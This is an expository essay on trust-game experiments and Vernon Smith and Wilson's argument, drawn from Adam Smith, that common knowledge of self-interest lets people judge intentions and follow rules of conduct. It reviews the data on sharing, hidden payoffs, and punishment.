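# How common knowledge of self-interest can support other-regarding conduct in agents that follow rules

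## The trust game and the puzzle of cooperation between strangers

The trust game is an experiment in which one person can give up a sure sum of money and let a stranger decide whether both of them come out ahead. Economists have run it since the 1990s because the usual theory of self-interested choice makes a sharp prediction about it, and people keep acting against that prediction. The economists Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson have used the game to support an argument, drawn from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), about why people treat each other decently. In their view, people can act for the good of others without wanting that good for its own sake. Everyone knows that everyone prefers more to less, so people can tell who gains and who loses by an act, and they learn rules of behaviour based on this knowledge.

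In one version of the trust game, Person 1 moves first. He can end the game, in which case the experimenter pays each player $10, or he can pass the move to Person 2, which raises the total from $20 to $40. Person 2 then either shares, which gives Person 1 $15 and herself $25, or keeps all $40 and leaves Person 1 with nothing. The players don't learn each other's identity and play only once, and Person 1 can't respond to Person 2's choice. Deck's *An experimental investigation of trust and sequential trade* describes the game as a trade that no court enforces. A seller spends $10 to supply something the buyer values at $30, and has to hope that the buyer will then pay the $15 price.

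### Solving the game backwards

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player takes the highest payoff for themselves. Person 2 moves last and can have $25 or $40, so she takes $40. Person 1 can work this out in advance. He would get $0 by passing and $10 by ending the game, so he ends it. Each gets $10, although they would have received $15 and $25 if he had passed and she had chosen the $25. Game theorists call this solution the subgame perfect equilibrium. It gives each player a plan that is the best reply to the other's plan from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

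The reasoning takes a few lines, but it uses quite a lot of assumptions:

- Each player prefers more money to less.
- Each player chooses by their own payoff alone, so that the other's money has no bearing on the choice.
- Person 1 knows what Person 2 stands to earn, and knows that she will choose in this way.
- Person 1 reasons from the end of the game to its beginning.
- Nothing outside the game counts: no later meeting, no reputation, no onlooker whose opinion matters to the players.

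Textbook treatments tend to assume more than this. *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust*, for instance, gives the standard assumption that players selfishly maximise their earnings and that this is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A game with two moves doesn't need such a strong condition. Gillies and Rigdon (2008), in *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games*, work out the minimum that Person 2 must know. If she is purely selfish, she needs to know only her own two payoffs at the last move. She has no use for information about what Person 1 earns or what he gave up to let her choose.

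The first two assumptions on the list are easy to confuse, but Vernon Smith and Wilson's whole argument depends on distinguishing them. Self-interest in the narrow sense the argument needs, which economists call non-satiation, is just the preference for more. It determines what benefits a person but not what she will choose. A dinner guest may want the last slice of cake and still leave it on the plate, and Person 2 can likewise prefer $40 to $25 and still take the $25.

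### What players actually do

Three sets of experimenters ran the $10 game with the same payoffs: McCabe and Vernon Smith (2000), in *A comparison of naïve and sophisticated subject behavior with game theoretic predictions*; Cox and Deck (2005), in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*; and Gillies and Rigdon. Vernon Smith and Wilson (2014) pooled the results in *Fair and Impartial Spectators in Experimental Economic Behavior*. Of 98 first movers, 46 passed, and 31 of the 46 second movers who then had a choice shared.

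| Study | First movers | Passed | Second movers who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Vernon Smith | 24 | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Cox and Deck | 24 | 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Gillies and Rigdon | 50 | 21 | 14 of 21 |
| All three | 98 | 46 (47%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |

(The figures for Cox and Deck are what remains of the pooled total after subtracting the other two studies.)

Backward induction fails to predict either player's move, but the two failures differ in kind. Person 1's pass might be an ordinary gamble. He gives up a certain $10 for a chance at $15, so he breaks even if second movers share two times in three, and in the pooled data they shared very slightly more often than that. First movers who passed earned $10.11 on average, eleven cents more than those who ended the game, while their counterparts averaged $29.89. Nearly all the gain from passing went to second movers, and a first mover who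 cared only about his own earnings could reasonably have either passed or ended the game.

Person 2's behavior is harder to explain. She has nothing to guess about, because Person 1 has already moved, yet two times in three she takes $25 rather than $40. With only 46 second movers, the true rate could be anywhere from a little over half to nearly four-fifths, but the predicted rate was zero.

Players may depart from the equilibrium because they don't understand the game. McCabe and Vernon Smith tested this by running it with undergraduates and with advanced graduate students who had studied economics and game theory. The two groups made similar choices, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest difference. Still, the graduate students could have derived the equilibrium and didn't play it.

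A more serious qualification is that the players in the pooled experiments were anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter, who had to know their choices in order to pay them. Cox and Deck also ran a version with a payment procedure that kept the experimenter from matching choices to people. First movers passed as often as before, but 10 of 14 second movers now kept the $40, as Vernon Smith and Wilson report. An earlier draft of Cox and Deck's study has a similar result at half the stakes, with 17 of 30 first movers passing and only 4 of the 17 second movers sharing. EconPort's *Trust Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports Cox and Deck's conclusion that the privacy of the payment, not the size of the payoffs, explains why their data differ from other experimenters'. So the two-thirds figure describes people whose choices the experimenter could trace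 to them. Some of them may have shared in order to look decent to the experimenter, and any explanation of the baseline has to allow for that.

The $10 game is a simplified version of an experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995 as the "investment game". The first mover could send any part of a $10 endowment to the second mover, the experimenter tripled it, and the second mover could return any amount. By Cox and Deck's summary, 28 of 32 first movers sent more than $1, and 11 of those 28 got back more than they had sent. First movers thus trusted more often than in the $10 game but profited less often when they did. The comparison is loose, because a first mover who can send $3 can risk less than one who must send everything or nothing. The name "trust game" is older. In *Trust Games and Beyond*, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) trace it to a two-choice game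 by the economist David Kreps. In that game, both players got nothing if the first mover didn't trust the second, and $10 each if the second mover honoured the trust. Betrayal cost the first mover $5 and earned the second mover $15.

### From behaviour to preferences

Many economists responded to results like these by keeping the assumption that people maximise utility but changing what the utility function includes. On this view, if Person 2 gives up $15 so that Person 1 can have it, she must value Person 1's payoff. She has social preferences, meaning that her utility depends on other people's payoffs as well as her own.

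Vernon Smith and Wilson object to the word "must". The experimenter sees other-regarding behaviour, which is conduct that responds to how it helps or hurts others, whatever the motive. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith, Scientist and Evolutionist* (2019), an essay on a website about Adam Smith's thought, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues introduced the phrase in 1994 because they did not want to prejudge the cause. This caution had faded by 2002, when Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher wrote that a substantial number of people "exhibit social preferences". The essay's objection is that people exhibit choices, not preferences.

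Someone who cares enough about Person 1's earnings will share, but it may be a mistake to infer that everyone who shares cares about those earnings. Social preferences of the right strength are sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. Suppose that one second mover takes the $25 because she is glad for Person 1 to have his $15. Another has no particular feelings about Person 1's finances, but she has learned that people shouldn't take all the money from someone who has just taken a risk for them. She is following a rule of conduct, a learned pattern that links a kind of situation to the action that others approve in it. A third shares because she is embarrassed at what the experimenter might think. All three make the same choice, so the record of that choice can't distinguish their motives.

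An economist might answer that a utility function only records choices. If the rule-follower reliably takes $25, we can represent her as maximising some function, and calling that function a social preference does no harm. Vernon Smith and Wilson accept that such an equivalence may exist case by case. But they object that refitting the function after each surprise leaves out the process that produced the choice, and so gives no insight into why people choose differently when the circumstances change but the payoffs don't.

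That complaint is fair, but it also applies to the people who make it, because a theory of rules that vary with circumstances can fit almost any result after the event. Vernon Smith and Wilson concede that their reading yields no specific prediction for a single play of the $10 game. Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the imagined neutral judge through whom a person assesses her own conduct, could disapprove of keeping the $40, since Person 1 gave up a sure $10 to make it possible. The spectator could also accept it because everybody knew the rules and agreed to play. An experiment can distinguish the rival accounts only if it holds the payoffs fixed and changes something else, such as whether Person 1 had any choice about passing. The logical point shows only that sharing doesn't prove that social preferences exist. It gives no reason to think that people lack them, and the AdamSmithWorks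 essay accepts that rule-following and social preferences can coexist.

### The proposed mechanism

In *Humanomics*, Vernon Smith and Wilson (2019) set out their alternative as a chain that begins with self-interest as common knowledge: all people prefer more to less, and all of them know this about each other. Anyone can therefore see who gains and who loses from an act by comparing what it gives each party with what the other available acts would have given them. People use this comparison to judge what the actor intended. Through years of making such judgements and being judged themselves, they learn which actions other people will go along with in which situations, and these lessons become their rules of conduct. In a new situation they follow the rule that seems to fit. On this account, Person 2 in the trust game takes it for granted that Person 1 likes money and sees that he gave up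 a safe $10 in a way that could only make her richer. She reads the pass as a deliberate kindness, and she shares because she has learned that one returns kindnesses. She does not need to value Person 1's earnings for their own sake.

The AdamSmithWorks essay lists the assumptions of the standard solution beside those of the rule-following solution. Both start from common knowledge that the players are self-interested and non-satiated, and in both the players reason backwards through the game. In the standard solution, Person 1 does this to predict what Person 2 will take. In the rule-following solution, each player does it to work out whom each move would help or hurt, and from that, what the person making the move intended.

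An experimenter can bring the payoffs close to common knowledge among strangers by reading the instructions aloud to the whole room, which Gillies and Rigdon describe as the usual method. No announcement can do the same for what the players care about. In *Disclosure of Belief–Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2024) point out that other-regarding preferences cannot be common knowledge in these experiments, because the subjects play with anonymous partners. The textbook assumption of universal selfishness has a more serious problem, since nobody can know something false, and 31 of 46 second movers did not behave like selfish maximisers. Non-satiation is a much weaker assumption. Person 2 may have no idea whether Person 1 is kind, honest or religious, but she can be fairly sure that he would rather have $15 than nothing.

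"Common knowledge" is Vernon Smith's modern term. Adam Smith wrote of "self-love", and Vernon Smith and Wilson say they infer the role of common knowledge from their study of his book. The axiom is therefore their reconstruction, and the mechanism could be right even if Adam Smith never had it in mind. He does clearly distinguish preferring from choosing. He grants that every individual "naturally prefers himself to all mankind", but adds that no one dares to look mankind in the face and admit to acting on that principle.

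## What common knowledge of self-interest tells each agent

Vernon Smith (2016), in *The Fair and Impartial Spectator*, puts the axiom in modern terms. Each person has a utility function, U(own), that depends only on the money that person gets and always rises with it. Since everyone knows this about everyone else, everyone can see that an act hurts those it leaves with less money and benefits those it leaves with more.

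In the $10 trust game, Person 2 gets $10 if Person 1 ends the game and either $25 or $40 if he passes, so his pass benefits her whatever she does next. If she then keeps the $40, she hurts him, because he would have had $15 if she had shared and $10 if he had ended the game. Working this out doesn't require knowing anything about Person 1's character.

The axiom ranks each person's outcomes separately, with no common scale for comparing them. Person 2 can tell that sharing is better for Person 1 and worse for herself, but not whether the $15 matters more to him than to her. So the axiom can't settle what she should do, which on Vernon Smith's account is the role of rules of conduct.

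### Preferring more and taking more

In game theory, common knowledge of rationality means that everyone will choose what they judge best, and that this is common knowledge. The textbook treatment of the trust game adds that players care only about their own earnings. Vernon Smith thinks economists went wrong by applying this rule of choice in all circumstances. He still assumes that people prefer more to less, but not that they always act on that preference.

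The difference affects how Person 2 interprets a pass. If she takes it as common knowledge that both players maximise their own earnings, the pass makes no sense to her, because Person 1 should have foreseen that she would take the $40 and should have kept his $10. She can only conclude that he made a mistake or that her assumption was false. If she assumes only that he likes money, then he may be generous, hoping for $15, or both.

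Some evidence also suggests that people don't hold the stronger assumption about each other. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) asked players what they expected of their opponents in a game where two people take turns choosing whether to stop and collect or let the game continue. In one version continuing could make both players better off, and in the other the total was fixed. When both could gain, players were less likely to maximise their earnings given their stated beliefs. They were also less likely to believe that their opponents would maximise, or that their opponents believed the same of them.

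The players presumably liked money equally well in both versions, but they acted on that liking differently and expected others to do so too. A preference for larger totals could produce the same pattern, so Wang's result counts against common knowledge of rationality but doesn't favour any particular replacement.

### Two agents with no wants of their own

Other-regarding conduct can depend on self-interest, because an agent who wants to satisfy others needs them to have preferences of their own. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and each wants only that the other be satisfied. Neither can find out which restaurant would please the other, because neither has any preference apart from pleasing the other.

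The problem is easy to see in algebra. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two friends' levels of satisfaction. If U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁, any two equal numbers solve the equations, and the restaurant doesn't appear in them at all. Suppose instead that each counts the other's satisfaction at some fraction, so that U₁ = aU₂ and U₂ = bU₁, with a and b between zero and one. Then both levels are zero wherever the friends eat. Now give each friend some interest of their own, x₁ and x₂, such as money or a dinner they would enjoy:

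U₁ = x₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = x₂ + bU₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) / (1 − ab)

and the solution for U₂ has the same form. Each friend's satisfaction now depends on definite things, and each can work out how to please the other.

So benevolence requires somebody to have wants of their own. This doesn't count against social preferences, because the last pair of equations describes two people who care about each other and still avoids the circle. Many social-preference models also avoid it by making a person's utility depend on the other person's money rather than their satisfaction. Someone who gives Person 1 $15 out of affection still assumes that Person 1 would like to have it, so these models need non-satiation about as much as Vernon Smith's does. The restaurant example rules out only a world in which everyone is purely altruistic.

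### How many levels of knowledge the trust game needs

Of the endless series of statements that make up common knowledge, the proposed mechanism uses only the first few:

1. To help Person 2 on purpose, Person 1 must know that she prefers more money to less and that passing gives her more.
2. To see the help as intended, Person 2 must know that Person 1 knew this. Otherwise her gain might be an accident. She must also know that he likes money and gave up a sure $10, or she can't see that he took a risk.
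3. To expect her to see it that way, Person 1 must know that she knows that he knew.

Person 2 might regard the pass as an offer ("I pass, you share"), in which case she must also know that Person 1 expected her to understand it as one. Beyond that, it is hard to see what further levels of knowledge would add. Person 2 moves last and has seen Person 1's choice, so she doesn't need to guess how he will respond to her guess about him.

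Gillies and Rigdon set a stronger condition for theories in which the two players carry out an unwritten contract. Both parties to a contract must know what is at stake, they argue, so the payoffs must be common knowledge between them. But they allow that a good enough approximation to common knowledge will do, and that the closer the players come to it, the more likely Person 2 is to see the pass as trust.

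People also seem to need less than strict knowledge. Vernon Smith writes in his AdamSmithWorks essay that a person must know who is likely to gain or lose by an act, "or at least be able to reasonably expect to guess". If each of the three links above independently has a 95% chance of holding, the whole chain has about an 86% chance, which is probably enough for Person 2 to treat the pass as deliberate help. At 80% per link, the chance falls to about half.

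The doubts are unlikely to be independent, since a person who thinks everyone likes money will usually think everyone else thinks so too. That makes the chain more reliable than the multiplication suggests. It is also a reason to start from a preference as widespread as the one for money. A few levels of belief could support the mechanism if they are confident, but probably not if they are weak.

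Person 2 still does not know why Person 1 passed. If she knows that he likes money, she also knows that he may have passed because he wanted the $15. Common knowledge of self-interest lets her infer that he could foresee her gain, but whether she owes him any gratitude also depends on what she judges his intentions to have been.

### Experiments on common knowledge

Higher levels could matter more when people choose at the same time and each wants to contribute only if the others do. What Anna gives then depends on what she expects Ben to give, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and neither can see the other's choice first. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra studied a game of this sort in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (2006). Each of five players received 10 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into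 a common account. The experimenters doubled the amount in the account and divided it equally among the players, so each contributed token returned only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it but two tokens to the group as a whole.

When a group finished, its members wrote advice for the next group, and each later received half as much as their successor earned. In the private condition, each player saw only their own predecessor's advice. In the public condition, all five players received the same sheet with all five pieces of advice, and each knew that the others had it. In the common-knowledge condition, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud.

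Players contributed 64.4% of their tokens on average in the common-knowledge condition, 47.8% in the private condition and 37.5% in the public condition. Groups with no advice contributed 50.4%. Players who knew that everyone had the same sheet gave less than players who had seen a single private note, so an added level of knowledge did not always raise contributions.

What people wrote explains much of this result. When they knew an experimenter would read their advice to the whole group, nearly 60% recommended contributing everything. In the public condition, the most common recommendation was to contribute nothing. To separate the content of the advice from the way players received it, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave identical advice to eight new groups and read it aloud to four. Those four contributed 64.5%, and the other four contributed 51.5%.

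Hearing the advice together seems to have had a separate effect, about half the size of the gap between the public and common-knowledge conditions in the main experiments. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0015 suggests, because there were only four groups on each side and players in a group reacted to one another for ten rounds. The experimenters also made advice common knowledge, but didn't vary whether players knew that other people like money. Still, the experiment suggests that people treat "we all heard this" differently from "we all have a copy", even though the logical difference is small.

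In *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, Wolff came closer to making preferences themselves common knowledge. Three players each had €20 and could contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Beforehand, each participant had filled in a schedule stating how much they would give for every possible combination of contributions by two other people. Wolff then showed each player the schedules of both other members of their group. He used the schedules to calculate the group's equilibria, the outcomes where every player gives the amount their own schedule lists for the other two players' contributions.

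Play came closer to these equilibria when the schedules were visible, but people still gave more than predicted in groups where the only equilibrium was for everyone to give nothing. Most players chose the best reply to what they expected the others to do, but their expectations were often wrong, even though each player could name up to four combinations. In the groups where universal free-riding was the only equilibrium, about a third of participants seemed to expect substantial contributions from people whose schedules marked them as free-riders. A button that displayed the equilibria didn't help much, and neither did reducing the group to two players.

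Wolff's participants had far more information about each other than Vernon Smith's axiom provides, and they still predicted each other badly. Applying the axiom doesn't require such predictions, since a player can know that a contribution would help someone without knowing what that person will do. But to pass in the hope of $15, Person 1 in the trust game must also predict what the other player will do, and he can't do that from non-satiation alone.

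Better knowledge of preferences needn't produce more cooperation. Wolff calculated the equilibria for every group that could be formed from his 236 participants, and in 60% of those groups the only equilibrium was for everyone to free-ride. If the players in such a group predicted each other perfectly and followed their own schedules, they would contribute nothing.

### Hiding the payoffs

In the trust game, experimenters can interfere with the mechanism more directly, by hiding from each player what the other stands to gain. Gillies and Rigdon also ran a private version of the game, in which question marks replaced the other player's payoffs in each player's instructions. In that version, 15 of 45 first movers passed, compared with 21 of 50 when payoffs were known, and only 3 of 15 second movers shared, compared with 14 of 21.

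The fall in sharing, from 67% to 20%, is large enough to take seriously even with so few players. Hidden payoffs may well discourage first movers from passing too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gillies and Rigdon report a significant fall in passing, with a p-value of 0.011, but that doesn't fit their counts. A standard test of 15 out of 45 against 21 out of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. In a separate set of runs they found a wider gap, with 6 of 30 first movers passing when payoffs were private and 19 of 43 when they were known.

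Vernon Smith and Wilson explain the result with their own account. If Person 2 can't see what Person 1 gave up or what he will receive, she has no basis for approving or disapproving of either choice, so her own earnings matter more by default. But an altruist who wanted to give Person 1 more money also couldn't tell which option would do so. The private game therefore shows that sharing depends on knowing who gains, as both theories predict.

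A third condition in the separate runs distinguishes the theories better. Person 2 saw all the payoffs and knew that Person 1 saw only his own. In these runs, every Person 2 chose what to do assuming Person 1 had passed, so the experimenters got an answer from all of them.

| Who knew the payoffs | Second movers who chose to share |
|---|---|
| Each player knew only their own | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Person 2 knew both, Person 1 only his own | 11 of 50 (22%) |
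| Common knowledge | 20 of 43 (47%) |

In the middle row, a second mover who cares only about how much each player ends up with already has all the information she needs. Telling Person 1 the payoffs as well should make no difference to her, but the rate of sharing more than doubled. Vernon Smith's mechanism can explain this difference. When Person 1 can't see her payoffs, he can't have known that passing would help her, so she has less reason to treat the pass as a kindness. The difference is probably the best evidence that people respond to the second level of knowledge as well as the first. Other motives are still needed to explain why 22% shared with someone who could not have known that he was helping them.

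A later paper by Gillies and Rigdon, *Plausible Deniability and Cooperation in Trust Games* (2019), suggests another explanation. It finds that otherwise trustworthy people are tempted to keep the money when the other player doesn't know that they know how he will be affected. Person 2 can take the $40, and Person 1 will suppose that she had no idea what it cost him. On this reading, she knows what she ought to do but has an excuse for not doing it. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications. If she lacks a reason for gratitude, no rule about returning kindness applies to her, whereas if she only has an excuse, a rule does apply and she follows it partly to avoid blame.

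An earlier experiment points in the same direction as the private game. McCabe, Rassenti and Vernon Smith (1998), in *Reciprocity, Trust, and Payoff Privacy in Extensive Form Bargaining*, compared six treatments that varied how they matched players, what the players could earn and what they knew about each other's payoffs. As Gillies and Rigdon summarise it, when payoffs were private in a game that allowed both trust and punishment, players moved towards the backward-induction outcome, which gave both of them less money than they could have earned. Privacy did less harm in Vernon Smith's market experiments of 1962, where, they add, private information about values was enough to produce the competitive equilibrium even with few traders.

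All of these trust experiments hide the payoffs, but every player could still assume that people like money. In the private game, Person 2 knew that Person 1 would prefer more money, but not which of her two choices would give him more. People need both pieces of information to tell who is helped, so removing either should disable the mechanism. The experiments remove only the payoff information, so they test the axiom only indirectly.

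A direct test would keep the payoffs visible and vary what players know about each other's wants. Almost everyone wants money, so the experimenter could pay in something else, such as chocolate, after privately asking each participant whether they wanted any. In the first group, players would learn nothing about each other's answers. In the second, Person 2 would learn that Person 1 likes chocolate, but Person 1 would learn nothing about Person 2. In the third, the experimenter would read both answers aloud. If Vernon Smith is right, Person 2s who like chocolate should share most often in the third group, because only there can they be sure Person 1 knew he was giving them something they wanted.

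The trust game of Attanasi and colleagues comes closest to testing the axiom, because they disclose second movers' preferences to the players. But these preferences concern how second movers respond to other people and their beliefs. Testing the axiom would require disclosing whether the players want the reward at all.

### Adam Smith's opening sentence

Vernon Smith says that Adam Smith's model does not in any sense treat preferences as the source of people's concern for others. This is hard to accept because the opening sentence of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* describes something that sounds much like a social preference. Adam Smith writes that however selfish we suppose man to be, principles in his nature interest him in the fortunes of others and "render their happiness necessary to him", though he gains nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it.

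Vernon Smith and Wilson quote a similar passage, where Adam Smith says that we naturally give our good wishes to all men, even the most distant. They point out that he then says we have no duty to be anxious about people whom we can neither help nor hurt. They read him as describing conduct, and therefore focusing on cases where our actions make a difference. This fairly describes his view of duty, but the good wishes are still real.

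Some passages do favour the axiom. The most useful one Vernon Smith cites is Adam Smith's remark that "We are not ready to suspect any person of being defective in selfishness". It is about what people assume of one another, so it comes closer to common knowledge than a remark about human nature would, but it covers only the first level of the series. Vernon Smith and Wilson also deny that Adam Smith saw self-interest as the primary human motive. This is consistent with the axiom only if one distinguishes a person's preference for more from the motives they act on.

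The text supports the claim that people prefer more for themselves and assume the same of others, but not the stronger claim that they have no direct concern for anyone else. The mechanism needs only the first claim. But if people have both self-love and a natural interest in others' happiness, quoting Adam Smith can't settle which of them leads Person 2 to share.

### The newspaper seller

Money can also be a poor guide to what benefits someone. Vernon Smith gives an example in the AdamSmithWorks essay. He sometimes bought a $2 newspaper for $5 from a man who worked on a traffic island near his home in the Tucson suburbs. One day he held out the $5 and told the man to keep the paper. The man pulled back both hands and said that he only sold newspapers. Vernon Smith took the paper, and the man smiled and accepted the money.

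The seller would have made more money by accepting the $5 and keeping the paper to sell to someone else, but he turned that offer down. Vernon Smith comments that neither of them doubted that the other preferred more money to less, and that conduct mattered more than the small sum involved. On that view, his refusal is consistent with the axiom that people prefer more money, because he liked money but declined some of it to follow a rule about earning it.

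But the axiom was also supposed to let people see who gains from an act, and here it misled Vernon Smith, who proposed it. He compared the payoffs, concluded that his offer was doubly generous, and nearly insulted the seller. One could keep the axiom by counting the seller's standing as a businessman among the things he wants more of. But then an onlooker would need to know something about the person, as well as the payoffs, to tell who is helped and who is hurt.

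Missing information about others' interests matters little in an anonymous laboratory game, where money is nearly all that the players can give each other. It matters more among neighbours, and perhaps even more with AI agents whose interests are unclear. Vernon Smith got this information from a newspaper seller's reaction, which taught him that he could overpay for a newspaper but couldn't refuse to take it.

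## Judging intentions: when an act earns reward or punishment

In the trust game, Person 1 gives up a sure $10 by passing, which gives Person 2 some idea of whether he meant to be kind. In his AdamSmithWorks essay, Vernon Smith says that players infer intentions from an action's opportunity cost, the best alternative the actor turned down. If the experimenter had ordered Person 1 to pass, Person 2 would have gained the same money but learned nothing about his intentions.

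Person 2 can infer only part of Person 1's intention from his opportunity cost. Beneficence, Adam Smith's word for the conduct at issue, means intentionally helping another person without being forced to. Vernon Smith and Wilson (2013), in a draft of *Sentiments, Conduct, and Trust in the Laboratory*, add that a selfish man can't be beneficent even if what he does is good. By that standard, a Person 1 who passes only because he hopes for $15 hasn't been beneficent. But he gives up the same $10 as a Person 1 who passes out of kindness, so Person 2 can't tell the two apart by what they gave up. She can infer that he acted deliberately and took a risk, but she has to judge from her experience of people whether he meant to help her.

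### The four propositions

Vernon Smith finds four propositions about reward and punishment in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Adam Smith makes these points in the course of his argument and does not number them.

1. Only intended help deserves a reward, because only intended help makes people grateful.
2. Failure to help deserves no punishment. Help is something people give freely, and in Adam Smith's words the mere lack of it "tends to do no real positive evil".
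3. Only intended hurt deserves punishment, because only intended hurt makes people resentful. The greater the hurt, the greater the resentment and the punishment.
4. Merely refraining from hurt deserves no reward. As Vernon Smith puts it, there is no reward for stopping at a red light.

Gratitude and resentment justify reward or punishment only if an impartial spectator could share them. Person 2 might feel bitter that Person 1 didn't pass, but if the spectator wouldn't share her bitterness, Person 1 doesn't deserve to suffer for it. On Vernon Smith's reading, the criminal law also punishes greater hurts more heavily. It punishes murder most heavily, and it punishes theft more heavily than breach of contract because a thief takes what we already have, while a contract-breaker only disappoints our hope of gain.

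The propositions treat failing to help very differently from hurting, but the payoffs don't distinguish the two. When Person 1 ends the $10 game, Person 2 gets $10 instead of at least $25. If she compares what he did with what he could have done, he has cost her $15 or more, which looks like hurting her. To see it as a mere failure to help, she needs a baseline, such as the $10 each gets if nobody takes a risk. Most people would probably accept that baseline, but it amounts to a rule about what people owe each other, and nobody can derive that rule from the knowledge that everyone likes money.

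### A pass that Person 1 could not refuse

If people infer intentions from the available alternatives, taking away Person 1's alternative should change what Person 2 does, even if her own choice stays the same. McCabe, Rigdon and Vernon Smith tested this in 2003 with different payoffs, as Vernon Smith and Wilson report. Person 1 could end the game with $20 for each player or pass. If he passed, Person 2 could share, which gave each player $25, or keep more for herself, which gave her $30 and him $15. In this version, 63% of first movers passed, and 65% of the second movers who got to choose shared.

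In the other version, Person 1 had to pass, and Person 2 knew it. Only 33% of people in Person 2's role shared. Sharing cost Person 2 $5 and gained Person 1 $10 in both versions, so someone who looked only at the final payoffs would have made the same choice in each. The large drop is good evidence that many people care how they came to be better off.

It's less clear which of Adam Smith's propositions explains the drop. Gratitude is one possibility, since a compulsory pass gives Person 2 nothing to be grateful for. But a voluntary pass also lets Person 2 hurt Person 1. If she keeps the larger share, he ends up $5 worse off than if he hadn't trusted her, whereas after a compulsory pass he never had the $20 to lose. She may share to reward him or to avoid injuring him, and the experiment can't separate these motives. Intentions also can't explain why a third of second movers shared after a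 compulsory pass. Vernon Smith and Wilson suggest that these players wanted to do something praiseworthy even though nobody had been kind to them.

An imagined pass also seems to have less effect than a real one. In Gillies and Rigdon's experiments with known payoffs, 67% of second movers shared after an actual pass, but only 47% did when they had to decide in advance what they would do if Person 1 passed. These decisions were binding if Person 1 did pass, so the payoffs and the opportunity cost of passing were the same in both cases.

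Vernon Smith and Wilson explain that in the ordinary game Person 1 conveys his intentions before Person 2 has to choose. That fits the idea that people feel gratitude when someone does something for them, which isn't quite the same as working out in advance that they would owe it. The gap of 20 percentage points could still be due to chance, because a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.13. But Casari and Cason found a similar pattern in 2009 in a trust game with different payoffs, which makes chance less likely.

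### Five games with and without punishment

Vernon Smith and Wilson began their test of the propositions about punishment with a slightly more generous trust game. Person 1 can end it with $12 for each player or pass. If he passes, Person 2 can share, giving him $18 and herself $30, or keep, giving him $6 and herself $42. His worst payoff is $6 rather than nothing so that he can pay to punish her in some versions of the game.

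They then added moves to this baseline game:

- In the first variation, Person 2 can punish a failure to help. If Person 1 doesn't pass, she can leave the payoffs at $12 each or cut both to $10.
- In the second, Person 1 can punish a hurt. If Person 2 keeps the money, he can accept the $6 or cut both payoffs to $4.
- A control game gives Person 2 a move if Person 1 doesn't pass, but all she can do is confirm the $12 each.
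- The last game has both options to punish.

The players were 296 students at a private university, and each played one game once, with an anonymous partner.

| Game | First movers who passed | Second movers who shared | Players who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 of 49 (55%) | 18 of 27 (67%) | no option |
| Can punish failure to help | 10 of 25 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 15 |
| Can punish hurt | 16 of 25 (64%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 3 of 7 |
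| Control, extra move only | 14 of 25 (56%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | no option |
| Can punish either | 17 of 24 (71%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | failure to help: 2 of 7; hurt: 2 of 5 |

The baseline results are close to those of the earlier $10 experiments, and two-thirds of second movers shared in both. This fits the claim that intended help earns a reward, but the baseline alone doesn't rule out the other motives for sharing.

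None of the 15 second movers who could punish a failure to help in the first variation did so. Adam Smith's theory and the textbook theory both predict this. In the textbook theory, Person 2 cares only about her own earnings, so she wouldn't pay the $2 that punishing cost. The result shows that few people, if any, resented the failure enough to spend $2 punishing it, but it doesn't show whether they felt any resentment. With only 15 players, the true rate of punishment could be as high as about one in five.

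A later working paper, Vernon Smith and Wilson's *Equilibrium Play in Voluntary Ultimatum Games* (2017), reports that eight more second movers could punish a failure to help, and none did. But two of the seven who could do so in the game with both kinds of punishment did. Vernon Smith's 2016 essay says that no one in the test chose to punish, and doesn't mention those two. Across all the games, 2 of 30 second movers punished a failure to help, so people seem to do it rarely.

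Punishment for hurt is harder to reconcile with pure self-interest. Person 1 had to pay $2 to punish and could gain nothing by it, since the game was over, yet five of the twelve first movers who could punish did. These five cases are the best evidence in the experiments that intended hurt earns punishment, but they are few. Vernon Smith and Wilson predicted that Person 1 would punish in this situation, but most didn't. The prediction may have been stronger than the theory requires, because people can agree that someone deserves punishment without wanting to pay for it themselves.

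Both kinds of punishment cost the punisher $2, but they did very different amounts of damage. Person 2 could take only $2 from a first mover who hadn't passed, while Person 1 could take $38 from a second mover who had kept the money. Some players may have punished hurt more often simply because their $2 did more damage, so a direct comparison doesn't establish that people resent a hurt much more than a failure to help. A better test would make the damage equal as well as the cost.

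None of the five games tests the claim that merely refraining from hurting someone earns no reward. An experimenter could test it by giving Person 2 a chance to take money from Person 1, then letting Person 1 pay Person 2 a bonus for not taking it. The claim isn't obviously true, since people sometimes feel grateful to someone who could easily have hurt them but chose not to.

### When the option to punish obscures trust

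Vernon Smith and Wilson were surprised that second movers shared less often after a pass in the first game that allowed punishment for a failure to help. Only 4 of 10 did so, and nobody used the option to punish. That option was no longer available once Person 1 had passed, so it shouldn't have mattered to a player who considered only the choices still open to her.

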